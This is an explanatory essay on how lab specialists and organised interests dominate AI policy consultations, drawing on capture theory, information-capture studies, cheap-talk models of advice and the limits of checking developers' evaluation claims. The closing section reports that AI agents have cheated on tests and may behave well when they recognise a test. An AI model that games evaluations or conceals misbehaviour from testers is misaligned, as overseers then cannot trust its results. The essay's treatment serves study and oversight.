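# Expert and Interest-Group Dominance in AI Policy Consultations

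## How AI policy consultations work and what dominance means

In an AI policy consultation, a public body, or a body that writes rules for it, formally asks outsiders for views or evidence before deciding how to govern artificial intelligence. Officials in the United States, the European Union, Britain, Canada and Australia all ran or promised such consultations in 2025 and 2026, on subjects ranging from the security of AI agents to the labelling of AI-generated images. They consult partly because it is expected by law or good practice, and partly because they lack knowledge, since much of what is known about how the largest AI models behave is held by the companies that build them.

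Because of that gap, a call open to everyone can end up drawing mostly on two groups. The first is lab-employed specialists, the technical experts who work for companies that develop advanced AI models. The second is organised interests, meaning the companies, trade associations, unions, campaign groups and funded non-profits that regularly take part in policy-making. Critics call this dominance. How serious the criticism is depends on the kind of proceeding, because the rules on who may speak, who decides and who must explain the decision vary widely.

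### Four forms of consultation

American agencies consult through a docket, the public file of a proceeding, which includes the comments submitted. Before proposing anything, an agency can issue a request for information. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal body that develops measurement methods and technical guidance, issued one in January 2026 on AI agents, systems that plan and take actions with little human involvement. Its *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) invited anyone to answer 24 questions, "particularly" agent developers, deployers and security researchers. Officials promised only to consider every relevant reply. NIST later published an overview, *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information* (Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026), which lists what commenters wanted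 from government, such as implementation guidance. For a binding rule, the *Administrative Procedure Act* in the United States Code requires more. The agency must publish notice of the proposed rule, let "interested persons" send written data, views or arguments, consider what they send, and attach to the final rule a concise statement of its basis and purpose. Courts expect that statement to address the significant comments. The Act exempts interpretative rules and general statements of policy from these notice-and-comment requirements, so an agency can issue guidance on AI without a comment period.

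The European Commission and national governments run open consultations, usually with a discussion paper and an online form. In April 2025, the Commission asked stakeholders for their "practical experience" of the models that the EU AI Act regulates (*Commission seeks input to clarify rules for general-purpose AI models*, 2025). Anyone with relevant expertise had a month to fill in a survey, according to the AI Office's *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission Guidelines* (2025). The Office hoped to hear from model providers, firms that build on their models, civil society, academics and public authorities. The Commission alone decides, and the Office warned that its paper did not prejudge the outcome. The Commission's own consultation guidelines call for a published summary of replies, but no respondent can demand an answer. National consultations are similar. *Canada's AI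 Transparency Consultation* (2026), from the legal publisher Mondaq, describes a federal discussion paper whose results could feed into legislation or mandatory standards. Britain's data protection regulator addressed a narrower audience in autumn 2026, when it sought evidence from developers, deployers and experts for its guidance and a statutory code, the law firm A&O Shearman reported in *ICO Launches Call For Evidence On Agentic AI* (2026).

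In a standards committee, the participants write the text themselves. JTC 21, the joint committee of the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC, writes standards for the EU AI Act. National standards bodies, such as Germany's DIN and France's AFNOR, send the delegations, so a participant generally needs a national body's backing and an employer willing to give up a specialist's time. Members submit draft clauses and line-by-line amendments and settle the text by consensus as far as they can. The national bodies then comment and vote. The committee has to work through those comments, but it keeps no public docket, and outsiders can rarely find out why a clause changed. Once the Commission cites a harmonised standard (one written at its request) in the EU's Official Journal, products that meet the standard are legally presumed to meet the requirements it covers, which is known as a presumption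 of conformity.

Finally, a public body can choose who participates or who drafts the text. The EU's AI Office had independent experts draft the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a set of commitments that model companies may adopt to show that they comply with the AI Act. More than 1,000 stakeholders gave input over several rounds of feedback, the experts chose what to keep, and each company could then decide whether to sign. No one had to explain to participants why the experts rejected their suggestions. Advisory committees work similarly but produce recommendations. In the United States, the Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972 requires agencies to balance the viewpoints on such committees and, with exceptions, to open their meetings to the public, but agencies can ignore the advice.

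### The technical terms behind the questions

Many consultation questions rely on concepts that a lay respondent may not know. One is the evaluation, a test of what an AI model can do or how it tends to behave, such as whether it can find flaws in software or whether it obeys malicious instructions hidden in a web page. In its request on agents, NIST asked how someone could assess the security of a particular agent system and what information would help. Anyone may reply, but giving a useful answer more or less requires having run such tests.

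Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in FLOP (floating-point operations). For a large language model, it is roughly six times the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the model, multiplied by the number of tokens, or word fragments, in the training data. A model with one billion parameters therefore reaches 10²² FLOP after about 1.7 trillion tokens. The AI Office proposed to presume that a model able to generate text or images is "general-purpose", which brings duties under the AI Act, if its training compute exceeds that figure. It asked respondents whether compute was currently the best metric, despite its shortcomings. Heim and Koessler (2024) had already argued in *Training Compute Thresholds* that it was the most suitable metric for identifying models that deserve regulators' scrutiny. *Key concerns with the General-Purpose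 AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act*, a reply now in the German parliament's lobby register, preferred direct evaluations of capability but accepted compute for the time being as the easiest proxy to track.

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. British regulators have long required them of nuclear sites and offshore oil platforms. The law firm Piper Alderman reported in *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) that Australian ministers plan to make developers of the most advanced models identify and manage serious risks, but have left definitions and thresholds to consultation and drafting. A respondent who proposes what should count as managing a serious risk is in effect proposing what a safety case must prove.

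### Participants, information, results

Someone who complains that industry dominates AI consultations could mean that it is over-represented among the participants, supplies most of the information, or changes the result. These claims need different evidence, and a group can dominate in one sense but not another.

Even the simplest measure of dominance, who participates, depends on how one counts. Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, gathered 13,698 comments from 40 US federal dockets related to AI. They removed submissions under two pages, near-duplicates from mass campaigns and some other material, which left 2,664. Businesses were the largest group in that set, with 709 comments, or about 27 per cent, not counting trade associations, which formed a separate category. But the short submissions they removed included 8,327 from individuals, and in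 the full collection members of the public outnumbered firms many times over. Whether companies are over-represented also depends on the comparison group, which no dataset can settle. Companies make up a tiny share of the population, a larger share of the people who know the subject, and nearly all of those whom a rule on model developers would bind.

In the same comments, however, submissions from universities, civil society groups, trade associations and government bodies contained between 1.7 and 2.4 times as many citations as business submissions of equal length. Tran and colleagues concluded that their data gave little support to the idea that firms use public comments alone to overwhelm regulators with technical material. But citations measure only part of the information a regulator receives. A lab-employed specialist who describes how her own company's tests failed may cite nothing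 and still tell the agency something it could not have learned elsewhere. She may also prefer not to put it in a docket. NIST posts comments without redaction and warns respondents to leave out confidential business information, so the most valuable material may reach officials through meetings or committee seats.

Influence on the result is the hardest to establish. The European Commission's final guidelines set the threshold at 10²³ FLOP, which the law firm Freshfields noted was ten times the draft figure. A model trained with 5 × 10²² FLOP was therefore above the threshold in the draft and below it in the final text. The change may reflect developers' influence, but the AI Office had said from the start that the number was likely to change as the technology developed, and the Commission's own Joint Research Centre was supplying scientific evidence for the guidelines. Not every respondent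 with an interest in lighter rules focused on this number, either. *Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act* instead calls for raising the threshold for models with "systemic risk" from 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ FLOP. Crediting a group with the change would require knowing what the Commission would have done without that group's input.

Comparing draft and final text also misses anything that happened before the draft. In *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) asked AI policy experts how industry influences policy in the United States. Agenda-setting, or shaping which problems and options officials consider, came up in 15 of 17 interviews, more than any other channel.

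### Why capture is a stronger claim

A group could dominate in all three senses without achieving regulatory capture. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, reserve that term for cases where the regulated industry, by its own "intent and action", repeatedly turns regulation away from the public interest and towards its own. They argue that anyone alleging capture must offer a refutable account of the public interest, show that policy moved away from it and towards the industry's interest, and show that the industry deliberately sought the shift and plausibly caused an appreciable part of it.

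Benefit alone does not meet this standard, because a rule can suit an industry by mistake, by coincidence, or because a sensible public policy happened to please it. Intent alone does not meet it either. In an often-quoted letter of 1892, the lawyer Richard Olney advised a railroad president not to seek repeal of the law behind the new federal railroad commission, since the railroads could make good use of the commission. Carpenter and Moss point out that the letter records one man's prediction and is not evidence of what the commission went on to do. Someone who attributed the rise in the EU's compute threshold to industry dominance would have to argue that 10²² FLOP served the public better than 10²³, and then trace the change to company pressure. The first would be open to dispute, because the lower threshold might mainly have burdened small developers with fairly harmless models.

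Carpenter and Moss accept that this demanding test may miss real cases, but they think false alarms are currently more common. Even airline regulation under the old US Civil Aeronautics Board, which they consider the closest to a fully proven American case, lacks sufficient evidence of what the industry itself did. They also treat capture as a matter of degree. Under "weak" capture, special interests reduce the benefits of a regulation, but the public is still better off with it than without it.

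The public interest may be the least settled element in AI policy. Experts interviewed by Wei and colleagues in early 2024 named 14 different goals for regulating general-purpose AI, including preventing harm, competitiveness and legal certainty. Most did not think industry had captured US policy, though many disliked how much influence it had. The group was small, none of its members then worked for a company that develops such models, and the United States had made few binding rules on the subject at the time.

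Other writers use the word more loosely. Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, list 27 mechanisms, including lobbying, shaping public narratives and evading existing law, and identify 249 instances in 100 news articles. They say they did not try to measure how far capture occurs, so their count of tactics reported by journalists is better evidence of how companies try to gain influence than of how often they succeed.

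Groups other than companies can also capture regulation. Carpenter and Moss note that unions or activists may value safety or the environment more than the general public does, and could bend a rule accordingly. Such groups are established in AI policy. Birhane and colleagues recount how labour, consumer, environmental and technology groups launched a "People's AI Action Plan" to counter the White House's plan. Among the 38 commenters who most often cited their own organisation's work, Tran and colleagues counted 13 civil society organisations and 10 businesses. Non-profits that work on AI safety with philanthropic money are organised interests too. Heim and Koessler wrote their defence of compute thresholds at the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford, a non-profit whose funders have included Open Philanthropy. A year later, the AI Office sought comment on the metric they had defended.

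## Why technical complexity favours organised specialists

Company specialists and other organised groups can gain most of the influence over an AI rule even when nobody excludes the public. Political scientists, lawyers and economists have each explained part of how this happens. Some study who responds to officials and how much of the response officials can process. Others study whose help officials come to depend on and how far they can trust advice they cannot check. Most of these writers had other industries in mind, and some of their explanations fit AI better than others.

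### Who turns up

In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), the economist Mancur Olson asked why large groups with a common interest often fail to act on it. A better rule benefits everyone in the group, including those who did nothing to bring it about. Each member therefore weighs the time and money needed to contribute against their own share of the gain, and the group's total gain hardly affects the decision.

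Suppose that a change to an AI rule would save five developers $100 million, or $20 million each, and would cost 100 million members of the public $300 million, or $3 each. A serious technical submission costs $200,000 to prepare. Any of the five companies would pay for one alone. The public would lose three times what the developers would save, but no individual would spend $200,000, or even an evening reading the draft, to save $3.

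Eisner, Worsham and Ringquist (2006), in *Contemporary Regulatory Policy*, make the same argument about clean air. People who pay nothing to reduce pollution breathe the cleaner air anyway, so few would pay voluntarily. Protection from a dangerous AI system similarly covers people who have never heard of the consultation. Engstrom (2013) describes the resulting kind of capture as a structural problem, in which some interests keep winning because they find it easier to organise, even if no official is corrupt or foolish.

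Olson expected large groups to organise only under compulsion, or if members got something for themselves, such as cheap insurance. Yet environmental and consumer groups multiplied after he wrote. *Rulemaking in the Shade* (Wagner, Barnes and Peters, 2011) quotes the political scientists Burdett Loomis and Allan Cigler, who concluded in 1983 that free-riding was not "an insurmountable barrier" to forming a group. Jack Walker's survey of American associations, published the same year, offered part of the explanation by showing that many had started with money from foundations, governments or wealthy individuals. Philanthropists support many AI safety non-profits in the same way. Olson's logic then applies to the donors, so a harm that worries a large foundation gets full-time advocates, while one that worries no rich person may get none, however many people suffer it.

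The conflict over a policy also depends on who bears its costs. James Q. Wilson, in *The Politics of Regulation* (1980), sorted policies by whether their costs and benefits fall on a few people or on many. A safety duty for AI developers imposes costs on a handful of companies and spreads its benefits thinly. Wilson called this entrepreneurial politics, because such a rule usually needs a political entrepreneur to speak for the people who benefit. An exemption for the same companies would be client politics, in which a few gain and everyone else bears a small share of the risk. His scheme predicts open conflict over the duty, while the exemption passes with little public attention.

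Wilson left out how hard the subject is to follow. *Regulatory Issue Networks in a Federal System* (1986), by the political scientist William Gormley, classifies regulatory issues by complexity and salience. Gormley counted an issue as salient if it seriously affects many people, whereas most later writers use the word to mean how much public attention an issue gets. The two variables give four patterns of politics. The AI examples below are a modern reading of his scheme.

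| | Low complexity | High complexity |
|---|---|---|
| **High salience** | Hearing room politics: age limits for AI companions, bans on sexual deepfakes | Operating room politics: approval of advanced models before release, AI in medical diagnosis |
| **Low salience** | Street-level politics: the layout of a registration form, routine record-keeping | Board room politics: compute thresholds, test protocols, the wording of a harmonised standard |

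In the board room pattern, officials and a single set of interests work out the rule together, largely out of public view. Citizens' groups, politicians and journalists are much more active in the hearing room, where anyone can understand the question. Operating room issues also attract public attention, but lay people must leave much of the detail to specialists.

An AI policy can move from one cell to another as officials work on it. Many people have views on whether governments should control the most powerful models. Few have views on whether a model becomes "general-purpose" at 10²² or 10²³ FLOP, even though the answer decides who has to comply. As a law passes from parliament to guidelines and then to technical standards, it tends to move towards the "board room" cell, where issues are complex and attract little public attention.

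In *Administrative Law, Filter Failure, and Information Capture*, the legal scholar Wendy Wagner (2010) argues that Gormley treated complexity and salience as separate and so missed that complexity can lower salience. He classed air quality as both complex and salient. But when Wagner looked for press coverage of ninety American emission standards for toxic air pollutants, she found that major newspapers had mentioned only about 15 per cent of them in twenty years. People cared about clean air but had not heard of most of the rules that determined it. A party that wants to avoid public attention can therefore add complexity on purpose.

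Pepper Culpepper's *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011) compares how France, Germany, the Netherlands and Japan made their rules on hostile takeovers, a subject that matters greatly to company managers but interests few other people. Managers mostly got the rules they wanted. Culpepper attributes their success to their lobbying capacity, to politicians' and reporters' deference to their expertise, and to informal working groups where their representatives could help write the rules. These advantages helped managers much less on executive pay, which had become a popular grievance.

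If he is right, industry should do worse on the same AI question once the public starts to follow it. Researchers could test this by tracking one question as press coverage rises and falls, but journalists may cover a question because it is already contested, which would make coverage look more influential than it is. Companies seem to expect the effect. Bonardi and Keim's *Corporate Political Strategies for Widely Salient Issues* starts from the common assumption that political strategies work less well on widely salient issues, then discusses how firms can keep an issue from becoming one. Bonardi and Keim think activists make issues salient by setting off cascades, in which people take their cue from what others seem to know or approve of.

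### What officials can absorb

Groups that take part must then keep up with the volume of information. Wagner uses the term "information capture" for control over a regulatory decision that someone gains by supplying far more information than the message requires. It starts because American agencies must consider everything that commenters send during a rulemaking, but no rule limits how much they send or makes them pay for the time it takes to read. Appeal courts, by contrast, restrict the length of briefs and even the font size. Wagner calls the lack of such restrictions "filter failure".

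Companies have good reason to submit more material than the agency needs. A firm that may later sue wants every argument on the record, and an agency that may have to defend its rule in court wants to answer each one. As the file grows, following it takes everyone more work, but this hurts campaign groups more because they have fewer specialists to do the reading and struggle to interest donors in technical details such as the calibration of a measuring device. Some groups drop out, occasionally halfway through the process. Officials are then left with one well-informed party that can credibly threaten to sue over each of its objections, and with nobody to point out its errors.

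Older accounts of capture mostly involve officials who want something, such as a job in the industry. Wagner's account also covers officials who dislike the outcome and try to resist it. The dominant party does not have to act deliberately, although some do. In a 1978 book of advice to regulated companies, the economists Bruce Owen and Ronald Braeutigam recommended that a firm forced to hand over a damaging document should "bury it in a mountain of irrelevant material". Wagner adds that money is not decisive. A poorly funded group can dominate in the same way if the issue is salient and the group cares enough, or if it has information that others lack.

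To see how lopsided participation could become, Wagner and colleagues counted contacts on ninety toxic air pollutant rules that the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) issued between 1994 and 2009. They chose the EPA partly because it had a reputation for resisting industry, so an imbalance there would more likely come from the process than from easily influenced staff. Law students went through the docket indexes, where the agency had logged letters, calls and meetings, some of them from years before it published a proposal.

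| Average per rule | Industry | Public-interest groups |
|---|---|---|
| Informal contacts before the proposal | 84 | 0.7 |
| Formal comments on the proposal | 35 | 2.4 |
| Share of rules on which they commented | 100% | 48% |

Besides its informal contacts, industry averaged another 86 exchanges per rule through the EPA's formal requests for information. State regulators had nine contacts. On these averages, industry had about 120 informal contacts for each one from a public-interest group. The article puts the ratio at 170 or more, but its own figures do not support that. The two sides were most evenly matched after the EPA had finished the rules, when industry alone challenged nine, public-interest groups alone challenged four, and both challenged seven.

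The gap was widest while the agency was still deciding what to propose. American courts contribute to this because they may make an agency start again if its final rule departs too far from the proposal, so officials try to settle the substance before they consult the public. At that stage, the EPA writes to companies for data but has no similar reason to write to campaigners, who may not know that a rule is on its way.

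The counts are incomplete because the EPA had no duty to log early contacts, although former staff told Wagner and colleagues that they had logged contacts without favouring either side. About half of industry's early contacts were part of exchanges that the agency had started, so it is hard to call them a barrage. The counts also do not measure influence. Of the significant changes between proposal and final rule, 83 per cent weakened the rule, but the coders often disagreed about how to classify some kinds of change, and the study could not separate large changes from small ones.

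The legal scholar Steven Croley doubts that information capture happens much. He argues that if one group gives an agency biased information, a group with opposing interests will have the chance to rebut it. But this requires the opposing group to still be taking part, and public-interest groups were absent from the comment stage of more than half the air-toxics rules. Croley's examples are high-profile rules that drew impressive public-interest campaigns, and Wagner accepts that there are a few such rules each year. Croley and Wagner may be describing different kinds of rule, and if so, it matters which kind an AI proposal resembles.

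Only part of Wagner's mechanism applies to AI consultations. Officials and campaigners do face more technical material than they can master, but a request for information usually produces no binding rule to challenge, so the threat of litigation, which is central to her account, is weaker. That may be one reason why Tran and colleagues found so little sign of information capture in AI dockets. Another difference may be that officials and small charities can now sort a huge file with little effort using language models, which Tran and colleagues used to extract citations from the comments. It is harder to find out whether a company's account of its own unpublished tests is accurate, and for that officials still tend to turn to the people who ran the tests.

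### Why officials rely on interested experts

Richard Hall and Alan Deardorff's *Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy* (2006) offers an explanation for why lobbyists spend much of their time with politicians who already agree with them. A member of the US Congress cares about many issues and has too few staff to pursue them all. A lobbyist who supplies research, draft text and political intelligence on one issue reduces the work the member's office must do to make progress on it. The member then does more on that issue without changing position.

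The same reasoning applies, with some adjustment, to an official who writes AI guidance. Suppose she has forty hours to divide between two projects that matter to her, a rule on reporting accidents and a protocol for testing models. A developer sends a usable draft of the protocol, which saves her twenty hours. She finishes the protocol and makes some progress on accident reporting, but the protocol now follows the developer's outline. If a victims' group had sent a draft on accident reporting instead, that rule would have advanced further. Nobody has deceived or pressured her in either case.

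The air-toxics study gives examples from interviews by the political scientist Cary Coglianese. A corporate official described spending about nine months on a draft regulation, with a preamble and technical data, and sending the 300-page result to the EPA before the agency had properly started. "It had a tremendous impact," the official said. An EPA official said the agency consulted industry early to avoid writing ridiculous rules, "because we don't fully understand what the hell we are regulating".

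Hall and Deardorff describe lobbying as help for policymakers, which fits these cases, but they expect lobbyists to help their allies, and the EPA was not an ally of the companies it regulated. One trade association even sued the agency over a rule and kept helping the same officials. Companies may help an agency they oppose because, unlike Congress, an agency with a statutory duty cannot drop the issue and must produce some rule. A company that cannot prevent the rule gains by making its own version the easiest for the agency to adopt. Researchers could test this explanation in AI policy. If it is right, voluntary initiatives should attract help mainly from companies that like them, while mandatory ones should also attract help from opponents.

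Officials may also come to see things as the industry does, which scholars call cognitive or cultural capture and Engstrom describes as "the creeping colonization of ideas". James Kwak's *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis* (2014), which concerns the American officials who supervised banks before 2008, proposes three channels for this influence. Officials adopt the views of people they regard as members of their own group (identity), defer to those they see as more successful or cleverer (status), and give more weight to people they know and would prefer not to disappoint (relationships). Kwak thought that these influences matter most where the subject is so complex that the evidence leaves room for several answers, since officials then have to choose between them on other grounds.

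AI policy seems a likely setting for cultural capture. Many government AI specialists have the same degrees as lab employees, read the same papers, and have worked at a lab or might do so later. In 17 expert interviews by Wei and colleagues, cultural capture through status came up as a channel of industry influence in 7, and "information management", or control over what policymakers get to know, in 9. The interviewers had shown each expert a list of possible mechanisms, so these figures reflect which ones seemed plausible when prompted and are weak evidence of how often officials defer to companies.

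Cultural capture is hard to test, since an official and an engineer with the same training may share a belief simply because it is true. A convincing study would have to find officials whose contact with industry changed for reasons unrelated to their views, such as random assignment to working groups, and see whether their views changed too. Officials who studied with the staff of an AI safety non-profit, and admire them, may also accept their view of the risks as readily as they would a company's.

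### What uncheckable advice can convey

Suppose instead that the official defers to nobody, reads everything and knows that the lab has its own interests. *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982), by Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel, shows how much she could still learn from the lab. It is the standard economic model of advice that is free to give and that nobody can check.

Suppose a regulator must choose how permissive a rule should be, from 0 (strictest) to 1 (most permissive). The right value depends on facts that only an AI lab knows, such as how its models behave. Before hearing from the lab, the regulator considers every value equally likely to be right. The lab wants the rule to be 0.1 more permissive than the right value, and the regulator knows this. Each side's loss is the square of the distance between the rule and the value it wants. Without advice, the regulator's best choice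 is 0.5, which gives her an expected loss of 1/12, or about 0.083.

The lab cannot credibly report an exact value. If the regulator believed its figures, a lab that knew the right value was 0.5 but wanted 0.6 would report 0.6. A regulator who expected this would subtract 0.1, and the lab would then report 0.7.

A vaguer statement can be credible. Suppose the lab reveals only whether the right value is below or above 0.3. If it says "below", the regulator picks 0.15, the middle of that range. If it says "above", she picks 0.65. A lab that knows the value is exactly 0.3 would like 0.4, which is 0.25 away from both of her choices, so it has no preference between them. A lab that knows the value is lower prefers 0.15, and one that knows it is higher prefers 0.65, so each does best by telling the truth. A dividing line at 0.5 would not work. The regulator would choose 0.25 or 0.75, and a lab that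 knew the value was 0.45 would want 0.55, so it would falsely say "above" to get the closer choice.

No finer division works either. For the lab to be indifferent at a dividing line, the range above the line must be 0.4 longer than the range below it, which is four times the bias. Two ranges of 0.3 and 0.7 meet this condition and fill the scale, but three would need lengths of at least 0, 0.4 and 0.8, which add up to more than 1.

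Within a range of length L, the average squared error is L²/12, and the right value falls in that range with probability L. The regulator's expected loss is therefore 0.3³/12 + 0.7³/12, or about 0.031. Her loss would be 0.083 if she learned nothing from the lab, and zero if the lab reported honestly. The lower range shrinks as the lab's bias grows. Once the bias reaches 0.25, the range disappears and nothing the lab says about the right value is credible.

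| Lab's bias | Most ranges it can credibly distinguish | Regulator's expected loss with advice | Her loss if the lab sets the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 | 0.003 | 0.0001 |
| 0.05 | 3 | 0.016 | 0.0025 |
| 0.10 | 2 | 0.031 | 0.010 |
| 0.20 | 2 | 0.061 | 0.040 |
| 0.25 | 1 (advice is useless) | 0.083 | 0.063 |

The lab's statements are more informative when they go against its interest. On a scale from 0 to 1, "below 0.3" narrows the answer to less than a third of the range, while "above 0.3" leaves more than two thirds open. So officials can expect to learn more from a developer who asks for a strict rule than from one who asks for a lenient rule. They can also expect more detailed advice on questions where company and public interests are similar, such as preventing theft of a model, than on questions where they differ, such as who pays when a model causes harm.

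The last column helps to explain why careful officials might let companies write their own rules, an argument Wouter Dessein made in *Authority and Communication in Organizations* (2002). A lab that set the rule itself would use all of its knowledge and always choose 0.1 above the right value. The regulator's loss would be 0.01, a third of her loss from listening to the lab's advice. She can do slightly better by letting the lab choose any value up to 0.9, which cuts her loss to about 0.009. But letting the lab decide is attractive only if she has judged its bias correctly. If the bias is really above about 0.29, she would do better to ignore the lab and choose 0.5.

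Experiments give the model partial support. When people have played versions of this game for money, their messages have become less informative as interests diverged, as Crawford and Sobel predicted. But Hongbin Cai and Joseph Tao-yi Wang reported in 2006 that senders told the truth more often than the model predicts, and that receivers trusted them more. Students in a laboratory may be more honest than a company whose lawyers review each submission, so it would be unwise to expect the same extra honesty in a consultation.

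### Proof and rival experts

The results change if the lab can prove what it says. In *Good News and Bad News* (1981), Paul Milgrom considered a seller who may keep quiet but cannot lie, because the buyer can check any claim. If the lab is in that position and the regulator responds to silence by choosing 0.5, a lab that knows the right value is 0.7 will prove it, since a rule of 0.7 is closer to the 0.8 it wants. So will every other lab with a value above 0.5. The regulator will then infer a lower value from silence and choose a stricter rule, which will lead more labs to disclose. This repeats until she treats silence as a sign of the worst case and every lab with anything better to report discloses it, so her loss falls to zero.

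The lab also benefits when its advice can be verified. When nobody can check that advice, the lab's expected loss is about 0.041, because it often ends up with a rule that even it considers wrong. If it could prove its claims, its loss would be 0.01. A developer that expects to be in this position again should therefore want a trustworthy way to verify its claims, and a developer that resists verification gives the regulator a reason to wonder why.

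That inference is safe only if the regulator knows that the lab has the evidence. Suppose she thinks there is an even chance that the lab never ran the relevant test. A silent lab may then have nothing to report, and her best response to silence is a rule of 0.48. A lab with evidence that the right value lies between 0.28 and 0.48 will now keep quiet, because she cannot distinguish it from a lab that has no evidence. Requiring every developer to run a test and to say that it has done so removes this uncertainty, even before anyone publishes a result. Trade secrets also make silence harder to interpret, because they give a lab with favourable evidence a legitimate reason to withhold it.

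When an expert cannot prove a claim, the regulator can consult another expert. *A Model of Expertise* (2001), by Vijay Krishna and John Morgan, studies two fully informed experts who speak in turn. If both lean the same way, consulting both is never better than consulting only the less biased one. If they lean in opposite directions, consulting both always helps. This suggests that in an AI consultation, a tenth company that wants the same thing as the other nine adds little, while one competent opponent may add a great deal, a difference that a count of responses would not show.

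Krishna and Morgan proved that even two opposed experts cannot bring out the whole truth in a single round of statements, but may do so in a longer debate with a chance to rebut. Suppose a lab wants a rule 0.1 looser than the right value, a campaigner wants it 0.1 stricter, and the regulator makes the lab's proposal 0.2 stricter whenever the campaigner objects. If the right value is 0.5 and the lab proposes 0.6, the campaigner objects and the rule becomes 0.4, which the lab likes less than 0.5, so exaggerating backfires. But if the lab anticipates the objection and proposes 0.8, the campaigner objects and the rule becomes 0.6, the value the lab wanted. Most written consultations collect all responses by one deadline and allow no reply. On this account, a short second round for rebuttals could be more useful than a longer first one.

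The campaigner in this example knows as much as the lab, but real campaigners seldom do. The assumption of equal knowledge is the one that matters most for AI. An opponent without access to a model's test results can say that the lab has an interest in exaggerating, but the regulator already knows that. Krishna and Morgan's result most strongly supports consulting opponents who know the facts, such as rival developers, independent evaluators or former employees.

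### Where the advice model falls short

In these models, the regulator knows which way the lab is biased and by how much, but real officials may not. Wei and colleagues note that in the classic theory of capture, established companies seek heavy regulation to keep out competitors, whereas most of their interviewees feared that industry influence would make AI rules too weak. One company might want both a costly licensing scheme and lenient conditions for those who get a licence. An official who cannot tell which motive lies behind a recommendation may correct for it in the wrong direction.

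The regulator in theory has time to understand everything she hears, and no one can sue her. Wagner's work is about regulators who lack those advantages. A regulator who would in theory discount a lab's advice correctly may still adopt it the day before a deadline, because the only alternative is to write something herself.

Repeated dealings might discourage experts from exaggerating, since a lab that exaggerates this year may not be believed next year. That is probably why officials value people they have known for a long time. But Sobel showed in 1985 that an adviser with opposing interests can profit from telling the truth for a while, then using that trust to mislead on the decision that matters most to it. Staff turnover in government weakens this deterrent further, because the official who remembers an earlier exaggeration may have left.

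Finally, the models assume that there is a right value and that the lab knows it. Developers are often unsure what their own systems can do, and some disagree sharply with their colleagues about the risks. Even complete knowledge of a system would not settle how permissive a rule should be. A lab can report how often its system helped testers break into a computer, but whether that rate is acceptable depends on how people weigh the danger against the benefits, and the lab has no private information about that.

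## What outsiders can check in evaluations, compute figures and safety cases

Companies that reply to AI consultations usually support their position with test results, training compute figures, or an argument that their systems are safe enough. If officials can check a claim, they don't have to guess how much the company's interests influenced it. Whether they can check it depends mostly on who holds the data, which in AI is nearly always the company. Outsiders can quite often disprove a claim but can seldom confirm it.

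### Evaluation results

Suppose a developer opposes a mandatory test for biological risks and reports that its model gave no useful help to testers who posed as terrorists. To confirm this, an official would need the testers' questions, the tools they gave the model, the number of attempts, the scoring rules and the transcripts. She would also need the results for any version the company tested but did not mention. The company holds all of this, sometimes with a contractor who has promised secrecy. An outsider can put similar questions to the released model, but developers normally train released models to refuse such requests, so a refusal does not show what the model could do if someone removed the safeguards.

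Results also depend on elicitation, meaning how hard testers try to bring out an ability. They can give the model better tools, let it reason for longer, reword the task, retrain the model to stop refusing, or let it try again. If a model breaks into a test computer in 5 per cent of attempts, testers who allow one attempt per computer will report a success rate of about 5 per cent, while testers who allow 20 and count any success will report about 64 per cent (1 − 0.95²⁰). Both reports are honest, but readers cannot compare them without knowing the number of attempts. Developers have a commercial reason to try hard when they measure coding skill, but less reason when a high score could bring new legal duties.

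*What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) treats a test result as a lower bound on what a model can do, because other people may get more out of the model with methods the testers never tried. A company therefore cannot prove the claim "our model cannot do this" with any number of failed attempts, but a campaigner with an ordinary account can disprove it with one recorded success.

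Scores can also be too high, because AI agents sometimes cheat. When NIST reviewed transcripts from earlier tests, it found that some agents had solved tasks using information that the test designers had not meant them to have and that they would lack in the real situation. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government research body, used a language model to check each agent's reasoning and actions for cheating in its own tests. The institute treats the resulting cheating rates as lower bounds because the model may miss cases. Someone who sees only the final score cannot tell whether the agent cheated.

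Models may also behave well in a test because they recognise it as one. In 2026, a researcher writing for Redwood Research, an AI safety non-profit, was unsure whether current techniques alone would reliably catch a misaligned model a year later. A misaligned model pursues aims its developers did not intend. The researcher was discussing assessments by developers, who have far more access to their models than anyone replying to a consultation.

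The number of trials matters as much as the method. If a model misbehaves at a true rate *p*, the chance of seeing no misbehaviour in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. At a rate of 1 per cent, the chance of seeing none in 300 trials is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5 per cent. So a company that has seen no failures in 300 trials can be 95 per cent confident, the usual standard, only that the true rate is below about 1 per cent. Statisticians use a shortcut called the rule of three, which puts this upper limit at roughly 3/*n* after *n* trials without a failure.

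A system that handles a million requests a day and fails 1 per cent of the time would fail 10,000 times a day. To show that failures happen less than once in 10,000 uses, a company would need about 30,000 trials without a failure. If it ran only 20 trials without a failure, the true rate could be as high as 14 per cent. The company could write "We observed no attempts to evade oversight" after either test, so an official who reads this in a consultation reply should first ask how many trials the company ran.

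The rule of three also assumes that the trials are independent and resemble real use. The security company Gray Swan publishes far more than most testers, but its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026, still illustrates the difficulty. One of the tracker's benchmarks measures how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 per cent of runs and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0 per cent. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the test has 25 scenarios in 11 environments and that Gray Swan ran each variant five times.

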